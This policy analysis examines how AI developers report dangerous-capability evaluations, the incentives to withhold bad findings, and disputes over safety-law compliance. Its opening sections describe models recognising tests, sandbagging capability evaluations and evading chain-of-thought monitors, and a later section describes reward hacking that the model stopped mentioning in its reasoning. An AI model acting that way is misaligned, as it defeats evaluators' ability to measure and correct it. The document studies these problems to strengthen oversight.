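Testers now often find signs that a model suspects it is being tested. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from an audit of its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of this awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The percentages come from different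 tests, so they do not show that one company's model is more aware than another's.

Estimates of how often a model recognises a test may also be too low, because a model can recognise one without writing that down. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being tested, including when it doesn't say so. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card to emphasise that one related measure counts only what the model puts into words.

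A model that recognises it is being tested can skew tests of behaviour and tests of capability in opposite directions. In a test of behaviour, it might act better than it would elsewhere, so officials should be suspicious of good results. In a test of capability, it might deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging, so officials should be suspicious of low scores. A high capability score is still informative, because a model cannot fake breaking into a computer if the test requires the break-in to work.

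Suppose a model could solve 60 per cent of the tasks in a capability evaluation, but recognised the test 41 per cent of the time and deliberately failed whenever it did. It would score about 35 per cent. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the developer would sincerely report that the model had not reached it.

OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being caught. There is no evidence that it did this in its real evaluations. OpenAI stresses that the behavior occurred largely under instruction, and says that the model was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But if a model can hide underperformance when told to, a chain of thought that shows no sign of it is weak evidence that a low score is genuine. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring.

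Testers can partly guard against a model recognizing a test and underperforming. They can make tests look more like ordinary work, examine the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, or train it briefly on similar tasks, which makes underperformance harder to keep up. A developer that relies on a low score should report which of these methods it tried. It should also report how often the model recognized that particular test as a test, because readers can't tell from a single figure for the whole model which scores to doubt.

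### Reading one decision: GPT-6.2 Astra and biology

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold, one level lower, for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical risk. The biological and chemical decision is the most useful to examine because OpenAI had to show both that the model had reached High and that it had not reached Critical.

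Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it could meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process itself with laboratory equipment. The evidence therefore has to cover what the model can do for beginners, for experts and on its own.

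OpenAI's card lists the tests used for the High level separately from those used for Critical, and puts "additional informational assessments" under their own heading. This is good practice because readers can see which results were meant to support the decision. Mowshowitz reads the scores as slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra's on the High tests and slightly higher overall on the Critical tests. SecureBio also found mixed changes and no sudden jump. Both sets of results are consistent with keeping the model at the same level as its predecessor.

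*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several further tests in the card that are new. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. The test used 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have seen the answers in training, but the sample is small. In another, run by Sequitur Research, the model worked alone through a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes.

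In a pilot exercise, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw sensitive ideas about biological threats out of a version of its model without safeguards. The experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. OpenAI published this conclusion but withheld the detailed findings because it judged that they could point people towards dangerous ideas. That is a good reason for secrecy, but because the details stayed within the testing group, an official has to trust the judgement of two people.

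Turner quotes OpenAI's statement that it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result in the simulated laboratory. The test is relevant to whether a model could complete the process alone, but without a threshold, OpenAI had no preset rule under which a score would move the model to Critical.

The exercise with the two experts has a different weakness. The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for ideas, but the 2025 definition of Critical is about helping an expert. A model that gives a beginner few new ideas might still be very useful to a specialist who asks precise questions for months, and the exercise could not rule that out.

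OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and the laboratory test exploratory, so it would be unfair to treat either as the whole basis for its decision. The decision may well be right. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, doubts that the model deserves the Critical rating for biology, though he is not confident about this. A regulator with the power to do so should ask how many hours the experts spent, how they chose their prompts, and what result would have led OpenAI to choose Critical, since the answers would not help anyone make a weapon.

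### Comparing one company with another

The analysis above covers one company's decision. The AI Office has to do the same analysis for every signatory of the EU code, and would like to know which models carry more biological risk.

Governments currently cannot reliably compare capability results from different developers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by specialists in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, found that developers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ too much for easy comparison. One company might report a model's score against experts while another reports how much a model helped beginners, and no formula converts one result into the other.

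The study also found that evaluations focus on the version sold to the public. Developers increasingly offer vetted customers "trusted access" to a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity, and SecureBio notes that biological filters could likewise be turned off for trusted users. A reassuring result for the public version does not cover the version these customers use. GovAI also found that officials know little about how companies monitor and respond to biological findings, before and after release.

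GovAI makes nine recommendations, including that developers evaluate trusted access separately, report how well safeguards resist misuse, link each capability threshold to a specific response, and report uplift in a standard format. The last two would help officials most. If every company had to say in advance what it would do at each threshold, an official could see how a score had affected the company's actions. Developers could adopt some recommendations now, but others need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

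*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples that developers can imitate. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then applied the checklist to three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025. This showed that outsiders can use STREAM to grade real reports, but not whether the standard improves them, because the developers wrote all three before it existed. The paper also notes that several developers already share many evaluation details with government testing institutes, so a government may know more than a thin public report discloses.

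The first version of the STREAM standard covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. A developer could meet every criterion while reporting a weak test, but that would still be progress because readers could see that the test was weak. A separate standard, AEF-1, covers independent assessments, and SecureBio reviewed its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra against it.

Such a checklist mostly covers facts about the test. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the value judgements developers make, such as when to stop testing or how to count a refusal. Companies would have to enter their decisions on the list and explain them, but could still decide as they liked. This would suit a regulator that does not want to write the tests itself, but companies could give bland explanations unless officials challenged them.

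### What officials would not otherwise know

Despite these weaknesses, reports have given governments important information they would have struggled to get themselves. The clearest example is OpenAI's announcement on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to cross the company's Critical cyber threshold.

The evidence was strong because it consisted of successes. OpenAI reported that in expert-led assessments, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. The model had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. Weak elicitation or evaluation awareness could not have produced these results, and if either was present, the model can do more than the results show.

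The finding was also against OpenAI's commercial interest. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. A company can also benefit from advertising how powerful its model is, so officials should not take every alarming claim at face value. But OpenAI supported this one with specific attacks that others could examine, and it was reporting the newly found flaws from its 20-item test to the software's maintainers.

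Officials learned of the finding two days before the model's release, which left little time to prepare. They had more influence over the release of GPT-5.6 in June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government the models' capabilities before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. Officials got that information in a private briefing, and the public card recorded it afterwards.

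A government can also use a report to decide what to test next. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The institute had tested both models, with their cyber safeguards off, in a simulated company network that specialists had reviewed for security. Both models found a way in, although nobody had deliberately planted one.

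## Why can a truthful report still mislead?

A developer decides which tests to run and which results to publish. Suppose it tests ten ways a model could help with a cyberattack. The model is poor at eight and alarmingly good at two, and the developer reports only those eight results. Every sentence in the report is true. A California court might still find the report misleading, but the attorney general would first have to learn about the other two tests.

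Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly by looking at what companies tell their investors. Their models help explain what an official can infer when a report omits a result.

### When silence gives a company away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately concluded that a company will publish even bad evidence if readers know it has some evidence and it can publish that evidence at no cost but can't lie about it. The company publishes because readers would take silence to mean something worse. Economists call this optimistic result unraveling.

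Suppose each developer's model has a risk score from 0 to 1, with all scores equally likely, and everyone knows that every developer has tested its model. If no developer publishes its score, readers assume the average, 0.5. Every developer below 0.5 would then look better if it published. Once those developers have published, only the upper half is silent, so readers raise their estimate for silent developers to 0.75. Now developers between 0.5 and 0.75 gain by publishing too, which raises the estimate to 0.875. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

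If developers always published their results voluntarily, governments would hardly need to require it. But voluntary publication depends on officials noticing when a result is missing and treating that as a bad sign. If officials treated a missing result as no news, they would keep assuming a result of 0.5 for every silent developer, and any developer with a higher, and so worse, result would do better to say nothing. Half of the results would stay hidden even though every developer had tested.

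It also depends on companies telling the truth in what they do publish. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives an auditor as one example of what could guarantee this. The state laws' bans on false statements serve a similar purpose.

### When outsiders cannot tell whether a test was run

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the company earns. His explanation was that managers sometimes have no information, and investors can't tell when they do. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. A company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no information.

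Some developers really don't know about a relevant capability of their model. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. A model with that skill could keep signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning. Google could not have reported a score on the relevant benchmark when it released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

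A simple model shows how much risk developers can hide when outsiders don't know who has tested. Each developer has tested with probability p. Outsiders know p, but not which developers have tested. A developer that has tested knows its risk and either publishes it truthfully or says nothing. It wants outsiders to believe that its risk is as low as possible, so it publishes only if its risk is lower than what outsiders assume for silent developers. The highest risk that a developer will publish, t, must therefore equal the average risk among the silent ones.

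Two groups are silent:

- developers that did not test, a share of 1 − p, with an average risk of ½
- developers that tested and found a risk above t, a share of p(1 − t), with an average risk of (1 + t)/2

The average across both groups is t, so:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

Multiplying this out gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is:

t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

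| Chance that a developer has tested (p) | Highest risk it will publish (t) | Findings that stay hidden | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | Worst 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | Worst 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | Worst 9% | 90% |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 1 | Approaching none | Approaching all |

Even if only one developer in a hundred has not tested its models, the worst 9 per cent of findings stay hidden, and governments need those findings most.

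The outsiders in this model are right on average, but they can't tell which silent developers are dangerous. With p at 0.5, they assume a risk of 0.59 for every silent developer, although the true average is 0.5 for those that never tested and 0.79 for those hiding a result. An official who averaged only the published findings would get 0.29, when the average across all developers is 0.5.

The exact figures depend on simple assumptions: risk is spread evenly, publishing costs nothing, developers care only about looking safe, and a developer that has not tested cannot prove it. The most doubtful assumption is that the decision to test is unrelated to the likely result. Staff who use a model every day may well suspect what a test would find. If the developers with the worst suspicions are the ones that skip the test, a developer's silence indicates a higher risk than the table shows.

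The model also helps compare possible legal duties. Suppose a law requires developers to publish every result they have but leaves testing voluntary. If they all obey, silence means that a developer has not tested, and outsiders assume a risk of 0.5. A developer that tests will also report 0.5 on average, so testing does not improve its reputation on average, and the cost of the test is a reason not to run it. A developer willing to break the law can test and pretend that it didn't.

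If the law requires certain tests and a list of every test run, outsiders know that each result exists. This puts p at 1, so unraveling can work. Officials can easily spot a gap in the list and know exactly what to ask for. Requiring developers to run and list tests therefore matters more than requiring them to publish results, although there is no reason not to require both.

The EU code comes closer to such a duty than California's SB 53, because signatories must test their models and give the AI Office all relevant results. But each company decides which results are relevant, and the AI Office might never hear about a test that the company abandoned.

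### Pressure not to find a capability

In the small model, a developer that can hide bad results has every reason to test, since it can publish only the good ones. This changes when a bad result has consequences inside the company, as it did under Anthropic's original safety framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the prospect of very costly safeguards, or even a pause, gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

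Holden Karnofsky felt this pressure but, Gallagher reports, does not believe it led to any unreasonable decisions. Someone can feel pressure and still decide reasonably, because the evidence often supports more than one reasonable decision. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk of its model helping with weapons was high, even after a well-resourced randomised trial.

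When the evidence is this unclear, pressure can affect the outcome without anyone lying. A model might be so close to a threshold that a fair test would put it above the threshold half of the time. If the result is reassuring, the staff accept it. If it is alarming, they wonder whether something went wrong, run the test again and report the second result. They will then report that the model is above the threshold only a quarter of the time (½ × ½). Each report is accurate, and checking a surprising result is good practice. The bias comes from checking only the unwelcome results, and a reader could spot it only if both runs were listed.

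Karnofsky works for Anthropic and was defending its February 2026 decision to drop the commitment to pause, so he had a reason to stress the old framework's faults. Still, his admission about how the company had judged its own models was an awkward one to make. The May 2025 decision also went against the pressure he describes, since Anthropic took on the burden of stronger safeguards without proof that it needed them.

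He also gives an example of a published report making a company more careful. Anthropic had published an account of how its safeguards met its own standard. When staff later considered loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This kind of pressure works only if the company expects to publish again and somebody is likely to notice the change.

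### Antidepressants: what the regulator saw

Selective reporting is hard to measure because researchers need to see the unpublished results. They could do this for antidepressants because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including failed trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 drugs with the articles published in medical journals. A follow-up (Turner, Cipriani et al., 2022) did the same for four newer drugs.

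| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| Positive trials that appeared in journals | 37 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
| … of which journals reported them as such | 3 | 7 |
| … of which journals presented them as positive | 11 | 2 |
| … of which never appeared | 22 | 6 |

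A doctor who read every journal article on the older drugs would have found that 94 per cent of trials had worked (Medical Xpress, 2008), but the FDA's figure was 51 per cent. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals. Their average benefit over a placebo, measured against the normal variation between patients, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 across the full set of trials in the FDA's files.

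The two newer trials that journals presented as positive show how a truthful article can mislead. Both had failed on their own, but they were published only in a combined article, which used a different method of accounting for patients who had dropped out and reached a statistically significant result. The article reported the two separate failures, but only from the fifth page of the results section and not in the abstract, so a busy doctor would have missed them and concluded that the drug had worked.

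Turner and colleagues explain that the FDA could see the difference because companies send it their plans before a trial starts. A company therefore can't quietly drop a trial, or switch afterwards to a more flattering outcome than the one it said it would measure, without the agency knowing. In the small model, p is 1 for the FDA. Doctors didn't have these plans, so to them an unpublished trial looked the same as one that had never taken place. The researchers could compare the two sets of results because they got the FDA's files, some of them through a freedom of information request, according to NEJM Clinician.

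Reporting has since improved. Journals accurately reported 47 per cent of the negative trials of newer drugs, up from 11 per cent for the older ones. (The follow-up counts 4 such trials out of 37 in the older group, instead of 3 out of 36.) They also exaggerated the drugs' benefit by half as much. In between, the United States had opened a public registry of trials, leading journals had started to refuse trials that were not registered in advance, and Congress had required registration by law. Turner and colleagues think these changes played a major role, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough. Their sample is also small, and six of the 15 negative trials of newer drugs were never published. Enforcement has been weak, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

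A drug company wants its trial to succeed, whereas an AI developer reporting on a test of dangerous abilities usually wants its model to fail. Both are tempted to favor the result they want, and the remedy for both is to register the test and its measure of success before anyone knows the result.

Registration would be harder to organise for AI than for drugs. The FDA has leverage because it can refuse to approve a drug, while neither California nor the EU requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Drug trials are also easy to count because each one takes months and involves hundreds of patients. Developers can run a capability evaluation in an afternoon and repeat it throughout training, so a log of every run would be too long for officials to review. A registry could instead cover only the severe-risk tests that a developer plans to rely on when deciding whether to release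 a model, as long as it included every repeat of those tests.

Nobody outside government can currently make Turner's comparison for AI, because the EU's Model Reports and California's summaries of internal use are both confidential. If governments released them after a few years, when most of the technical details were no longer useful to attackers and rivals, researchers could check them against what the companies had told the public at the time.

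### Google reports its own mistake

Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news. In October 2026, Google published an account of a training mistake alongside its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. In one small training run, it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a program might change the test that checks it.

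Cheng quotes findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

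If Google had published only the 61 per cent fall, the figure would have been accurate, but most readers would have concluded that the model was cheating less. Google published the other figures too, though probably no reporting law would have required it to, because the run was not part of any production model.

The disclosure is evidence against the view that companies publish only what makes them look good. But Google had fairly little to lose by making it, because the mistake did not affect a product. A developer that found the same problem in its main model a week before release would face a much harder decision. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold is stronger evidence of candour, because the company also delayed parts of the release. We can't tell from either case how much bad news companies withhold.

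### Penalties for candour

If Google had faced a fine or a hostile investigation for describing its training mistake, its lawyers would probably remove the next account like it before publication. Other developers would then lose a useful warning about training a model on its own reasoning.

The small model gives a rough idea of how many more findings developers could hide if publishing carried a penalty. Suppose that publishing any finding hurts a developer as much as an extra 0.1 on the risk scale would. Even if everyone knows that all developers have tested, they now hide the worst 20 per cent of findings, up from none without the penalty. If 90 per cent of developers have tested, the hidden share rises from 24 to 35 per cent. Smith traces the idea of a disclosure penalty to a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia. In reality, the penalty would fall mostly on bad findings, which gives developers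 even more reason to hide them.

A large developer that admits to breaking its own framework gives the attorney general the evidence for a case under SB 53, although finding that its model is dangerous does not by itself lead to a fine. The developer could also lose customers or have to delay a release, which may cost far more than a fine.

Consequences should depend on the danger a model poses. If it needs stronger safeguards, the developer should have to add them whether the finding came from its own report, an auditor or an employee. Removing every consequence would encourage honesty, but a report of serious danger would then lead to no action. Officials could instead reduce the penalty for a breach that a company reports promptly, and reserve the heaviest penalty for hiding one.

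The penalty for hiding a finding also has to be large enough to deter companies. Suppose that disclosing a dangerous capability would delay a release and cost the company $50 million, and that officials would have a one in five chance of discovering the finding if the company hid it. The company could then expect to save money by hiding it unless the fine was above $250 million (50 ÷ 0.2). California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a list of the company's tests raised the chance that officials would notice the missing result to four in five, the fine would need to exceed only $62.5 million.

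## How complete are the reports, and do companies follow their own frameworks?

Outsiders can count what a company has published and compare its conduct with the promises in its safety framework, but they cannot count the findings it has hidden. Researchers have scored companies' disclosures systematically since 2023. Checks on whether companies keep their promises are much less systematic, and most of what the public knows about this comes from a handful of disputes.

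### How much companies disclose

The best-known measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and several other universities. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into a company's main model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards. The researchers asked each company to submit a report on its own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, they gathered the information themselves with help from AI agents.

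The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the method changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also scored some companies for the first time, including the two that came last. But some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell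 by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Harder indicators could explain a drop of 5 or 6 points, but probably not all of Meta's.

The totals are of limited use to an official worried about severe risks. IBM's 95 reflects openness about subjects such as data and energy as well as safety, and a company could score well while saying little about biological weapons. The findings on evaluations are more useful. Companies usually disclosed some test results but often left out details outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorization. Training compute was also among the most opaque subjects, even though it determines which companies have to report.

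The scores partly reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher. Effort doesn't explain all the differences, though, because Anthropic did not submit a report and still satisfied almost every indicator that OpenAI satisfied with one, as well as some that OpenAI did not.

Even complete reports can be hard to compare. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, and information about a model's use appeared under 97 of them. Most of the 100 cards probably come from small developers that no frontier law covers, so the problem is likely smaller for the AI Office or California. A regulator could still fix much of it simply by publishing a template.

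### How much the frameworks promise

The value of a safety framework depends on how definite its promises are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews existing research and does not score companies, found that frameworks share many methods but differ in how often companies test and how much room they leave between a test result and a threshold. In the worst case, some companies would pause development, while others would go as far as deleting a model's weights. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites a study that found companies had kept their previous voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, which matters more for preventing catastrophe.

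The most detailed scoring comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, and gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

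These numbers look terrible, but the criteria come largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already shown they can promise. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined them into a "peer ceiling":

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
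|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median by copying its competitors' best promises. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

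Stelling and colleagues also explain why these documents are hard to enforce. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Several judge their models' risk relative to what competitors have released, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking a promise. The researchers conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for improving a company's own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

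Their scores measure what companies wrote, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its written framework. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the work that supplied the criteria, so the paper partly measures how closely the frameworks match SaferAI's own view of good practice.

Both this paper and the latest transparency index appeared before SB 53 took effect. The closest thing to a scorecard since then is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. As background, the institute showed them which parts of SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws and the EU code applied to each area. The grades reflect the experts' judgement of good practice and do not measure compliance with any law.

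| Company | Safety framework | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. These findings suggest that the laws are making more information public, but that much of it still commits the companies to little.

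The letter grades are best treated as informed opinion. The experts could weigh the evidence as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Finally, the institute had to assume that companies' reports were truthful.

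Mistral's F may also rest on incomplete information. The graders recommended that the company publish a full safety framework, but Mistral has signed the EU code, so the AI Office may well have a framework that the graders could not see.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: when is a safeguard required?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity.

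OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If that is right, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore the law.

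OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify what it meant. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, according to Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's own findings. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said the same on X.

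Even if OpenAI's reading of the framework is correct, its position has a second weakness. The company says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It concluded from substitute tests and staff judgement that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing long tasks alone. OpenAI has since written that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, but it did not do so for autonomy here.

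The model reached High, and OpenAI considers its own wording ambiguous, but the company is still only alleged to have broken the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling has followed.

OpenAI could easily have prevented this dispute by publishing the clarification before the model was ready, when nobody knew which reading would be more convenient. SB 53 provides a procedure for such changes. Instead, OpenAI clarified the rule in the safety report for the model that depended on it, which made the explanation look like an excuse even if it was sincere.

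### Deep Think: when is a model new?

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The upgrade scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for its Deep Think upgrade, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Seven days after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project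 infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that the public had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for a week.

The dates, the scores and Google's replies are documented, but they don't prove the inference. The score comparison also makes the accusation look slightly stronger than it is, because it compares a mode that uses extra thinking time with a model that doesn't, and the extra time accounts for some of the difference.

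If the inference is right, Google's first reply was false and its model card came a week later than SB 53 allows. If Google's reply was accurate, an old model improved enormously because it ran for longer on each problem, and it is unclear whether that counts as a "substantially modified version" under the law. Either way, the public did not see the results of the additional evaluations at launch. Companies could settle such questions by naming the underlying model in each release notice, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

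### GPT-6 Astra: the missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time over a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI had published it on 28 May to meet the Californian law and the EU code. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of them it defines three tiers of increasing ability.

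*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving any of them a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project counts this as three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements.

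That second answer does not settle the legal question. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that this is the framework California's law requires, so it is the one OpenAI must follow.

OpenAI's document is worded more loosely than Forlini suggests. Forlini describes it as a commitment to assign every new model a tier for each risk, with particular safeguards attached to each tier. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it will "review the risk tiers" for each category when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It describes no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promises "appropriate" safeguards without listing which ones go with which tier, and it doesn't explicitly promise to publish a model's tier.

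Other passages support the Midas Project's position. OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, as well as from cyberattacks and weapons. It also says it documents the results of its risk assessments in a report that it equates with California's public transparency report. If OpenAI used the tiers to reach those results, a reader could reasonably expect to find the tiers in that report.

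For two of the four risks, the omission makes little practical difference, because OpenAI did publish GPT-6 Astra's levels under the older Preparedness Framework and the definitions are almost the same:

| Risk | Closest level in the Preparedness Framework | Can a reader work out GPT-6 Astra's tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical matches Tier 3 | Yes: Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | For biology and chemistry, High matches Tier 2 and Critical matches Tier 3 | Yes, for biology and chemistry |
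| Harmful manipulation | None | No, and the newer framework describes no tiers |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement covers part of it | No |

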